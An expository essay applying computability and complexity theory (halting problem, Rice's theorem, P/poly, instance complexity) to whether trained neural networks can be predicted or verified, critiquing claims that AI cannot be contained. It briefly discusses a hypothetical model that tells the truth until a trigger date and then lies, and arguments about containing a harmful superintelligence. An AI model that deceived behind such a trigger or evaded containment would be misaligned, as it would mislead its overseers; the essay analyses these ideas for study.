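# Computational complexity and the predictability of learned systems

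## What would it mean for a system's behaviour to be unpredictable in principle?

Computability theory studies which problems a computer can solve, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solutions require. Both fields are known largely for negative results, which are either proofs that no program can solve a certain problem or good reasons to think that no program can solve it quickly. Several writers have applied such results to neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. The usual conclusion is that computer science has proved that nobody can know what a neural network will do.

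The King's College London press release *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) quotes Hector Zenil, the senior author of a study, as having shown that sufficiently strong AI "cannot be fully controlled or predicted". The study's preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), argues that any artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system able to do every intellectual task a human can do) must be computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. The preprint infers from this that no outside observer can fully predict the system. Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"* makes a milder claim for readers in policy. Developers can measure everything inside a network exactly, and Ball expects them to make networks fairly or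 even very predictable, but perhaps never perfectly so.

Whether any of this follows depends on what a network is, what the theorems are about, and what counts as a prediction.

### A trained network as a fixed function

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a feed-forward network as a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple function f to each result, so its output is f(Ax + b). A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Training sets the weights and biases. After training they are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function, with exactly one output for each input.

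A very small network shows this. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

On the input (3, 5), the first neuron gives ReLU(−2) = 0, the second gives ReLU(2) = 2, and the output is 2. On (7, 1), the neurons give 6 and 0, and the output is 6. Each such calculation, from input to output, is called a forward pass. Because the weights are so simple, we can also see that the network always computes the distance between its two inputs.

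Trained weights are rarely tidy. Bollig gives a network with three ReLU neurons and weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. Its output is 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). Each output takes a minute to work out with a pocket calculator, but together they wrongly suggest that the network approximates the larger of its two inputs. On (−5, −3), all three neurons give zero, so the network outputs only the final bias of 0.07, although the larger input is −3.

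The same description fits a single step of a large language model, except that the layers are more elaborate and the step ends with a random draw. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, notes that such a network does not always give the same next token (a word or piece of a word), and models its output as a probability distribution. The forward pass computes the distribution, and the random draw then picks the token. The same text and weights give the same distribution, though the draw may differ.

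### Problems, instances and the cost of an answer

The theorems concern something other than single calculations. In computer science a problem is a question about infinitely many possible inputs, and each of those inputs is an instance of it. Satisfiability is the standard example. An instance is a logical formula such as

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. For this formula the answer is yes: set x and z to true and y to false. The problem of satisfiability is the same question about every formula that anyone could write down.

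An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow. A problem is decidable if a single algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer on every instance and always stops. Satisfiability is decidable because an algorithm can try every assignment. However, the number of assignments doubles with each added variable, growing from 8 for three variables to about a million billion for fifty.

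Complexity theorists sort decidable problems by how much computation they take. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time when given suitable evidence. For satisfiability, the evidence is an assignment, and checking it means reading through the formula once. ZDNET's news article *Can generative AI solve computer science's greatest unsolved problem?* gives the example of Sudoku, where a filled-in grid is easy to check but the work of finding a solution grows exponentially with the size of the grid. The article describes NP as the problems with no known easy solution, which is too narrow because NP also contains every problem in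 P. Whoever can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it again.

Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently posed the question in the 1970s, and most specialists expect the answer to be no. A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast general algorithm for any NP-complete problem, such as satisfiability, would therefore put all of NP into P, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

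Stronger conjectures about how slow such algorithms must be are also unproven. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, Twyman relays a claim that an AI system has found a method for solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, faster than one of these conjectures allows. Twyman is not a specialist and took the explanation from a chatbot. Complexity theorists were still reviewing the method when he wrote, and it would leave P versus NP open even if correct.

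NP-completeness is also a statement about the worst case, the hardest instances of each size. It is compatible with a great many easy ones. If every bracket in a formula contains at least one variable without a "not" in front of it, setting all variables to true satisfies the formula at once, however long it is. Average-case hardness is a different property and a more demanding one to establish: it concerns instances drawn from some stated distribution, and it can hold for one distribution and fail for another. Cryptographers need it, because a cipher that resisted attack only for a few exceptional keys would protect hardly anybody. (A further distinction, between one algorithm for all sizes and a separate circuit for each size, becomes important when the subject is a single network.)

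### A problem that no algorithm solves

Satisfiability can be solved by brute force, though slowly. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose such a procedure, H, exists. Then we can write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops immediately. Given its own text, q halts exactly when H outputs no, which means that it does not halt. H's output is therefore wrong in this case, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

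Textbooks commonly credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the problem nor the self-referential proof of its undecidability appears there, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He did prove closely related questions undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

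The proof rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) likewise states that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for all possible programs. Many individual programs are easy to decide. For example, one that prints a greeting and ends plainly halts. The whole text of q is available, but the problem is difficult because it asks whether a program ever halts, with no limit on the number of steps. Running a program for a million steps would show whether it halts within a million steps.

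### Five questions about what a system will do

"Predicting a network" can mean at least five different things, and a theorem about one of them need not touch the others.

- *The given-input question:* what will the system output on this particular input? An email has just arrived, and its recipient wants to know whether the spam filter will put it in the junk folder.
- *The all-inputs question:* does the system have some property on every input it could receive? A bank wants to be sure that its loan-scoring network never treats two applicants differently when they differ only in gender.
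- *The unlimited-time question:* if the system runs in a loop, with its output fed back as its next input, will a certain event ever happen? A heating controller adjusts each new setting from its last one, and the owner wonders whether it will ever settle down.
- *The ahead-of-time question:* can anyone have the result before the system has finished? A chess program computes for ten minutes before each move, and its opponent would like to know the move after one.
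- *The frequency question:* how often does a behaviour occur? An office manager wants to know roughly how many legitimate emails the spam filter will misfile next month.

Anyone who has a network's weights and a given input can find the output by running a forward pass. In a plain feed-forward network this takes about one multiplication per weight, or six for the two-neuron network above. The count is the same for every input, so the computation always ends. Computing the output is also easy as a problem in the technical sense, where every pairing of a network with an input is an instance, because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For a language model, a forward pass gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, with a random draw after each. A copy of the model that uses the same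 draws produces the same reply.

Stephen Wolfram is the best-known advocate of computational irreducibility, the claim that for many systems no method reaches a later state substantially faster than computing all the steps in between. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) exempts the forward pass of most neural networks because the data "ripples once through the system", which he considers too shallow a computation to be irreducible. He is less sure about ChatGPT, because it feeds its own text back into itself. He suspects that this makes universal computation possible in some formal sense, but he thought that in practice the system of early 2023 was doing almost entirely shallow computation.

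For most practical purposes, running a copy of a network can serve as a way of predicting it. An engineer who runs a copy of the spam filter on an email before it is sent knows in advance what the real filter will do with it, though the engineer cannot run the copy on every email that anyone might write. The objection that running a network is not predicting it is fair for the ahead-of-time question, which is entirely about how much computation the run takes.

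### Three senses of "cannot"

"Cannot" is ambiguous too. It may mean that no algorithm exists, as with the halting problem. It may mean that no fast algorithm exists, as with satisfiability if P differs from NP. Or it may mean that the person predicting lacks necessary information. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) makes a similar distinction between three sources of unpredictability in fully deterministic systems. The first is undecidability, as in Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The second is missing information, as in chaotic physical systems, where tiny initial differences grow until a long-range forecast would need infinitely precise measurements. The third is the lack of a shortcut, when a calculation is possible but takes as long as the process itself. The paper adds that this third idea makes sense only for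 an endless series of results, because the fastest program for any one finite result is the one that just prints it.

The remedies also differ. More computing power does not help with an undecidable problem, but narrowing the class of instances may. More computing power and smaller instances both help when an algorithm is slow. When information is missing, the remedy is better measurement or access to the weights.

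*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts several dozen limiting theorems into five groups by mechanism. The "deduction" group, which includes the results of Turing and Gödel, corresponds to the first sense of "cannot", and "intractability" corresponds to the second. "Induction" and "indistinguishability" both concern evidence that fits more than one explanation, which is the third sense. The fifth group, "tradeoffs", covers goals that cannot all be met at once and has little to do with prediction. The survey concludes that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100%. This is a much weaker claim than unpredictability, because a forecast can be right 99 times in 100 without such a guarantee.

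Anyone arguing that a network is unpredictable therefore has to specify which of the five questions they are addressing and what they mean by "cannot". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is one paper that does. It claims that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain of a Turing-complete (that is, universal) AGI. This claim addresses the all-inputs question and uses "cannot" in the no-algorithm sense, so a reader can go straight to asking whether the assumption of universality fits real systems.

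An essay in Scientific American argues that safe tests can never reliably show how a language model will behave in the real world. It compares a model that always tells the truth with one that tells the truth until a set date and lies afterwards. All the evidence from before that date fits both. The obstacle here is missing information, and how much is missing depends on what the tester has. A network's weights contain no clock, so if the model gets the date from its input, a tester who suspects such a trigger can enter a later date and run a forward pass. A tester with no idea what the trigger might be must search all possible inputs for it, and so faces the all-inputs question.

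The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* also invokes Turing and Gödel, but its result lies outside all five questions. The result is that in some cases a good neural network exists but no algorithm can reliably construct it, though anyone who already has a network can still run it.

The King's College London announcement rests on an argument by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that shifts from what a system cannot prove to what a forecaster cannot predict. They start from Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. They then argue that a universal AI will run into such statements and have to decide by rules of thumb or external data, "which may lead to unpredictable outcomes". But a rule of thumb inside a program is a computation, so a copy of the program given the same input will reach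 the same decision. If the decision depends on external data, the obstacle to predicting it is a lack of that data.

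## What does a hardness theorem say about one particular network?

In the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, each candidate algorithm H has its own program q that H gets wrong. Another candidate may be right about q. If H always outputs yes or no, anyone can find out whether q halts by running H on q and concluding the opposite, since q halts exactly when H outputs no. A programmer could build this correction into H, but the corrected algorithm would be wrong about another program, one built from the corrected algorithm's own text.

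### The order of the quantifiers

Logicians call phrases such as "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and their order matters. Compare these two statements:

- For every algorithm, there is an instance on which it fails.
- There is an instance on which every algorithm fails.

Undecidability is the first statement. The second is false for every yes-or-no problem. Take any instance and consider two programs, one that ignores its input and prints "yes" and one that ignores its input and prints "no". One of them is right about this instance, and it takes a single step. (Similarly, every exam may have a student who fails it without there being a student who fails every exam.)

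NP-hardness has the same structure. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones but need not lie in NP. If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem is wrong on infinitely many instances, because a programmer could correct a finite number by adding a list of the right answers. For each single instance, though, one of the two one-line programs is still right. Ordinary complexity theory therefore measures how the resources a general method needs grow with the size of the instances, and it assigns no difficulty to a single instance.

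Deciding whether a neural network has a certain property is NP-complete for some properties, but it may still be possible to find out whether a particular network has one of them. An NP-hardness theorem covers a problem whose instances are infinitely many networks. If P differs from NP, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that is correct for all of them. An algorithm that works on most networks remains possible, and so does a proof about a particular one. For example, we don't need a general algorithm to see that the two-neuron network described earlier computes the distance between its inputs.

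A program that prints the right answer is arguably useless to people who don't know which of the two programs it is. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a Turing machine that halts only if there is a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. His student Adam Yedidia built the machine with 5,372 states (a machine's states are roughly the lines of its program). One of the two one-line programs has always been right about this machine, but for years nobody could justify choosing either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, which, if it stands, means the machine never halts. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, is 17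 million lines long, and independent mathematicians have confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs.

So the objection is correct, but it concerns the work of finding and justifying an answer, which the usual theorems do not measure for a single instance.

### A table that exists but that nobody can build

The same reasoning covers everything a network does on a finite set of inputs. Suppose a network takes the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions on a medical form and outputs yes or no. A table with one row for each combination of answers would describe its behaviour completely, and would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

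| Binary inputs | Rows in the table | Time to fill it at a billion rows a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷³ years |

With 20 inputs, an engineer can fill in the table and use it to answer any question about the network. With 300, the table exists only in the sense that every mathematical function has one. Nobody could finish it or store it, because it would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). An engineer also can't work out what the rows contain just from knowing that the table exists.

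Computing any single row still takes only one forward pass. Answering the all-inputs question row by row becomes infeasible, but a method that uses the network's structure might need far fewer steps. The lookup table is therefore a poor argument that a network is predictable in practice. It does show that every question about a fixed network on a finite input set is decidable, because a program containing the table (or just the answer) would decide it.

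### A separate circuit for every size

Uniform complexity measures the resources needed to solve a problem with one fixed algorithm for instances of every size. Non-uniform complexity measures the resources needed when the solver can use a different circuit, or extra stored information, for each input size.

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) explains the difference between the two kinds of complexity through families of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, where Cₙ handles inputs of n bits. Every problem in P has a family in which the number of gates grows only polynomially with n. Some problems outside P also have such families, because C₃₀₀ need not have anything in common with C₃₀₁. If we also require that an efficient algorithm can produce Cₙ from n, only the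 problems in P remain. Without that condition, the problems with polynomial-size circuits form a larger class called P/poly.

Advice is another way of describing the same class. An ordinary polynomial-time algorithm receives an input x of length n together with an extra string h(n), the advice, which depends only on n. All inputs of the same length share the same advice, so h(n) cannot just be the answer for x. Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, give the definition, which is due to Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. A problem is in P/poly if the length of h(n) grows at most polynomially and some polynomial-time algorithm always gets the right answer from x and h(n). The definition does not require that anybody can compute h(n). (One can regard a network's trained weights as advice, since training produces them in advance.)

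For this reason P/poly contains some undecidable problems. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, ..., and let the instance made of n ones stand for the question of whether program n halts when started without input. No algorithm answers this question for every n, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But each length has only one question, so one bit of advice settles it, and Cₙ is a trivial circuit that always outputs yes or always outputs no. Each of these circuits exists, but no algorithm can produce Cₙ from n.

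More generally, every yes-or-no problem, even an undecidable one, has a circuit for each input size, because there are finitely many inputs of that size and a circuit can store the answer to each. Such a circuit may be as large as the full table of answers, and therefore too large to be practical.

A small amount of information can sometimes replace an enormous table. There are 2³⁰⁰ programs that are 300 bits long. Someone who knew how many of them halt could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never stop. This count fits into 301 bits, yet it is enough to determine whether each program halts. However, no algorithm computes the count for every program length, and no computable function of program length bounds how long the wait would be.

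### Why advice probably does not make NP-hard problems easy

Complexity theorists don't think advice can remove NP-hardness, even though one bit of advice can settle an undecidable question. Their main reason is the Karp–Lipton theorem of 1980, which involves problems with longer chains of quantifiers than those in NP.

A question in NP has the form "is there a y such that a quick check of x and y succeeds?" Questions one level up have the form "is there a y such that, for every z, a quick check of x, y and z succeeds?" An example is whether there is a smaller network that gives the same output as this one on every input, where y is the smaller network and z is the input. A third level adds another "there is", and so on. These levels make up the polynomial hierarchy, and most specialists expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not. If satisfiability is in P/poly, the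 entire hierarchy collapses to its second level, by the Karp–Lipton theorem as improved by Michael Sipser.

The proof takes a question of the form "for every y, is there a z that passes the check?" and turns the quantifiers round:

1. For any fixed y, asking whether a suitable z exists is a satisfiability question, so by assumption a small circuit decides it.
2. Such a circuit can also be used to find z. Set the first variable to true, ask whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable, switch the variable to false if it is not, and go on to the next variable.
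3. The original question therefore becomes "is there a small circuit that, for every y, finds a z that passes the check?"
4. A faulty circuit cannot produce a false yes, because any wrong z would fail the check.

Under this assumption, every question of the form "for every, there is" can be rewritten in the form "there is, for every". Repeating this swap reduces any longer chain of quantifiers to two. People who infer from a hardness theorem that one particular network is unpredictable make a similar swap, but without an assumption that justifies it.

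The theorem is conditional, so it does not prove that satisfiability needs large circuits. Ko and colleagues cite another result by Karp and Lipton, which draws a stronger conclusion for much shorter advice. If advice of logarithmic length is enough for satisfiability, then P equals NP. There are only polynomially many strings of that length, so an algorithm could try them all in polynomial time.

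Direct proofs that a problem needs large circuits are rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, for problems such as checking a list for duplicates, the known lower bounds on the size of general circuits had only been proportional to the length of the input. Two researchers found a slightly better bound in a long preprint that OpenAI published in November 2026, but specialists had not yet confirmed it.

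That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also published claimed proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Valiant conjectured that no such circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to plus. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that software had checked Anthropic's proof but no human mathematician had, and that the proof does not settle P versus NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson responded that for the first time he felt a proof that P differs from NP might not be far off.

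Even a proof that NP-hard problems need large circuits would not apply to a single network of fixed size, because "polynomial size" describes how a sequence of circuits grows. A sequence that includes the table with 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows can still grow polynomially if the circuits for all larger sizes are small enough.

### Complexity cores

Some instances nevertheless look hard in themselves, and theorists have tried to make this precise. Nancy Lynch introduced complexity cores in 1975. A core of a problem is an infinite set of instances on which every correct algorithm is slow: for any algorithm that solves the problem and any polynomial time limit, the algorithm exceeds the limit on all but finitely many members of the set. Lynch proved that every decidable problem outside P has a core. Later work, which Ko and colleagues cite, showed that NP-complete problems have cores in which the number of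 instances of each length exceeds every polynomial bound. (This presupposes that P differs from NP.)

A core comes close to the second order of quantifiers, because the same set is hard for every algorithm. But the definition allows each algorithm to be fast on finitely many members. For example, an algorithm can contain a table of answers to the first million instances in the core and solve all of them quickly. For the same reason, a core remains a core if we add finitely many easy instances or remove finitely many hard ones, so we can't infer anything about an instance's difficulty from its membership in a core.

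### Instance complexity

Ker-I Ko, Pekka Orponen, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe got round the table by charging for its size. Their programs may output "yes", "no" or "don't know". The instance complexity of x, for a given problem and time limit, is the length of the shortest program that

- stays within the time limit on every input,
- gives the right answer for x, and
- never gives a wrong answer for any other input, though it may output "don't know".

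The program that always prints "yes" no longer qualifies, because it is wrong whenever the answer is no. A program can still output the right answer for x and "don't know" for everything else, but it has to contain a description of x. Its length is roughly the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit.

Many instances need a much shorter program. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a ReLU network's output can ever be negative. One rule is to answer "no" if the network has one hidden layer, only positive output weights and a nonnegative final bias, and "don't know" otherwise. This rule is never wrong, because a sum of positive multiples of ReLU values cannot be negative. It fits into a few lines of code, so every network it settles has low instance complexity, even one with a billion neurons.

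Ko and colleagues prove that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant bounds the instance complexity of all its instances. If the problem is in P, a fast algorithm for it is a program of fixed length that covers every instance. Conversely, if such a constant exists, only finitely many programs are within that length, so an algorithm can run all the error-free ones together and take whichever answer appears.

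If P differs from NP, then for any constant c, every NP-hard problem has infinitely many instances whose instance complexity exceeds c times the logarithm of their length. If satisfiability had only finitely many such instances for some c, there would be only polynomially many candidate programs for each formula length, and an algorithm could run all of them on a formula. If two candidates disagreed, the algorithm would set one variable to true and then to false, and solve the two simpler formulas first. Their answers determine the answer for the original formula, so the algorithm could eliminate at least one wrong candidate. After polynomially many eliminations no disagreements would remain, and satisfiability would be in P.

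"Instance Complexity" defines a hard instance, in its strongest sense, as one whose instance complexity is within a constant of its Kolmogorov complexity. For such an instance, no fast, error-free method is much shorter than one that stores the instance with its answer. The paper proves that every problem that is hard for exponential time has infinitely many of these instances. For NP-hard problems, the proof also assumes that some problem whose yes-answers can be checked in exponential time cannot be solved in exponential time.

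They also conjectured that every problem too hard for a given time limit has infinitely many such instances. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (Kummer, 1994) refuted the version without time limits by constructing an undecidable problem whose instance complexity is only logarithmic in the Kolmogorov complexity. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) showed that the conjecture holds for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* (Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan) proves that almost every instance of almost every problem in exponential time has essentially the highest possible instance complexity.

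None of these theorems lets anyone identify a particular network as hard. Each holds only up to an unspecified constant, which for one instance of fixed size may be larger than everything else in the formula. The measure also depends on the programming language, again up to a constant, so a language with a built-in command for one difficult network would make that network trivial. Ko and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that instance complexity is uncomputable. Even a high value would mean only that no short, fast and error-free rule covers the case. Somebody could still know the answer, perhaps after a very long calculation.

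### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Logicians have written out, in full, individual Turing machines that are hard in a different sense. The standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF) are strong enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics, but ZF can prove neither that these machines halt nor that they run forever, provided that it does not prove false statements about Turing machines.

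One such machine lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, no such proof exists and the machine runs forever. A ZF proof that it runs forever would amount to a ZF proof that ZF is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A ZF proof that the machine halts would prove something false.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine small enough to write down, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the fewest states was 432 from August 2025 until October 2026, when four improvements in eleven days reduced it to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a computer-checkable proof.

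ZF cannot prove that this machine never halts, but a short proof exists once we add the axiom that ZF is consistent. The machine is therefore not a single instance that nobody can solve, as the second order of quantifiers would require. The stronger system fails on some other machine. Zwirn and Delahaye state the general result in the usual order: for every formal system, there is a machine that never halts although the system cannot prove it. BusyBeaverWiki describes a system that adds powerful axioms about very large infinite sets to ZF. It settles the machine with 215 states, but not another one with 493.

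A case can also be unsolved without being unsolvable. Mathematicians have determined which machines with up to five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, so any five-state machine still running after that will run forever. The step count is a piece of advice that took decades to find. For six states, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) counted 1,214 undecided machines at the end of February 2026. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge later used an AI system to find and prove compact rules for the behaviour of eleven six-state machines. The Russian-language report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) explains that the rules describe many steps at once, but that whether these machines halt remains unknown. Nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle them. The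 machine for the Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until November 2026.

### On a finite input set, a proof always exists

A claim about a fixed network's outputs on a finite set of inputs cannot be independent of set theory. Suppose the claim is that the network with 300 binary inputs never outputs yes for a patient under 18. One forward pass on a counterexample disproves the claim if it is false, and writing out the forward pass for every relevant input proves it if it is true. Each forward pass is finite arithmetic, so the proof needs only very weak axioms, even if the weights are complicated and nobody understands them. The machine with 215 states is different because its run has no last step, so no finite record of its steps proves that it never halts.

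The difficulty is the length of the proof. Checking every input could take up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ forward passes, which is too long a proof for anyone to write down. Sometimes a far shorter proof exists. If the two inputs of the two-neuron network are 32-bit numbers, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, but a one-line proof shows that the output is never negative. The output is the sum of two ReLU values, and neither can be below zero.

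No one knows whether such short proofs always exist. A false claim that a network never does something can always be refuted with a single input on which it does, but a true claim might have no proof much shorter than the full list of inputs. The corresponding question for satisfiability is whether every unsatisfiable formula has a proof of unsatisfiability whose length is polynomial in the formula's length. Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no for every proof system. Even if they are right, each system would have its own infinite collection of formulas without short proofs, and we could not tell from the theorem whether a particular network's proof is long or just hard to find.

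## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to trained systems?

Several papers conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an AI system is safe. Most rely on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do.

### Rice's theorem

For each input, a program either gives an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, which is a function that may be undefined for some inputs. A property of partial functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute one that lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property.

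Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* draws this distinction and places safety among the properties the theorem covers, because safety depends on what a system does.

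The proof turns any question about halting into a question about the property. Take the property of never outputting the word "fire", and suppose that some algorithm C could decide it for every program. To find out whether a program p halts on an input w, write a new program r that works as follows:

1. Ignore the input and run p on w.
2. If that run ends, output "fire".

If p halts on w, r outputs "fire" on every input. If p runs forever, r never outputs anything, so r has the property. We could therefore use C's answer about r to determine whether p halts on w. No algorithm can determine this for every p and w, so C cannot exist.

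The same construction works for any non-trivial property. If the function that is undefined everywhere has the property, r should end by computing some function that lacks it. Otherwise, r should end by computing one that has it. Such a function exists because the property is non-trivial.

The proof works only if r is one of the programs in question, and r may have to run p for any length of time and use any amount of memory.

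### Four arguments about AI

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) examines whether an algorithm could decide if a program will harm people. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then performs an operation called HarmHumans. Running T harms nobody, since T has no connection to the outside world, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could recognise harmful programs in every case would therefore solve the halting problem.

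To extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence (a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human), they assume that the superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine on every input and that its programming language includes HarmHumans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof but notes that it covers only arbitrary programs.

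The assumption is strong enough to make the question of harm undecidable if the machine is an interpreter that faithfully executes whatever program it receives. This holds even for a single machine, because each of its infinitely many possible inputs is an instance of the question. But a machine that can simulate every program need not run every program it receives, or carry out HarmHumans at the end. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. If universality alone made harm undecidable, the result would also apply to any such person.

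They also define containment strictly, requiring the controller to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that may stop some harmless programs is easy to build, for example one that runs only programs on an approved list. HaltHarm is also easy to contain, because a supervisor can let T run and refuse to carry out HarmHumans if the program reaches it, without knowing in advance whether T halts. Real harm rarely comes as a labelled operation, but the obstacle there is that nobody has described harm precisely.

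To illustrate how hard containment would be in practice, the paper cites five-state Turing machines. When it was published, mathematicians did not yet know whether about 40 of them halt, but they have since settled these cases.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, define alignment in terms of a judge rather than harm. The judge is a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns true or false, and a model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. They assume that the judge rejects at least one output and that every input has at least one output it would accept. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They stress that this result is about arbitrary models, and they see it as a reason to build models with guarantees from the start instead of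 checking them afterwards.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, summarises a related result by Agarwal (2026). Agarwal shows that determining whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over its full input domain is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures but NP-hard for feedforward networks. The undecidability therefore depends on Turing-completeness. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the input domain is unlimited. Großmann points out that these are worst-case results, so they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

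"The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment" makes the broadest claim. It assumes that the system is Turing-complete and that the verifier must be right about every system. It concedes that exhaustive search can certify any single finite structure, but argues that a guarantee for AGI would have to hold for every possible finite hardware configuration. It then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures.

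The proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem describes a Turing machine's run as a table with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. A logical sentence can require that the table begin correctly, follow the machine's rules and reach a halting state. A finite table that meets these requirements exists exactly when the machine halts, but there is no upper limit on how large it may be. A developer who wants to certify one network on one type of computer doesn't have this problem, because the size is known.

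The paper also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. It models self-modification as an operation that turns one program into the next. If the operation makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next rewrite. Developers can still check each version before it starts if it is a fixed finite system, although the paper notes that the system then has to stop after every rewrite.

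### What a feedforward network lacks

A feedforward network cannot serve as program r, because it would have to run p for as long as p takes, and a forward pass has the same number of steps for every input. Melo and colleagues make this point themselves and add that alignment is decidable if the inputs are L bits long, since a program can run the judge on all 2^L of them. The same is true of a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps.

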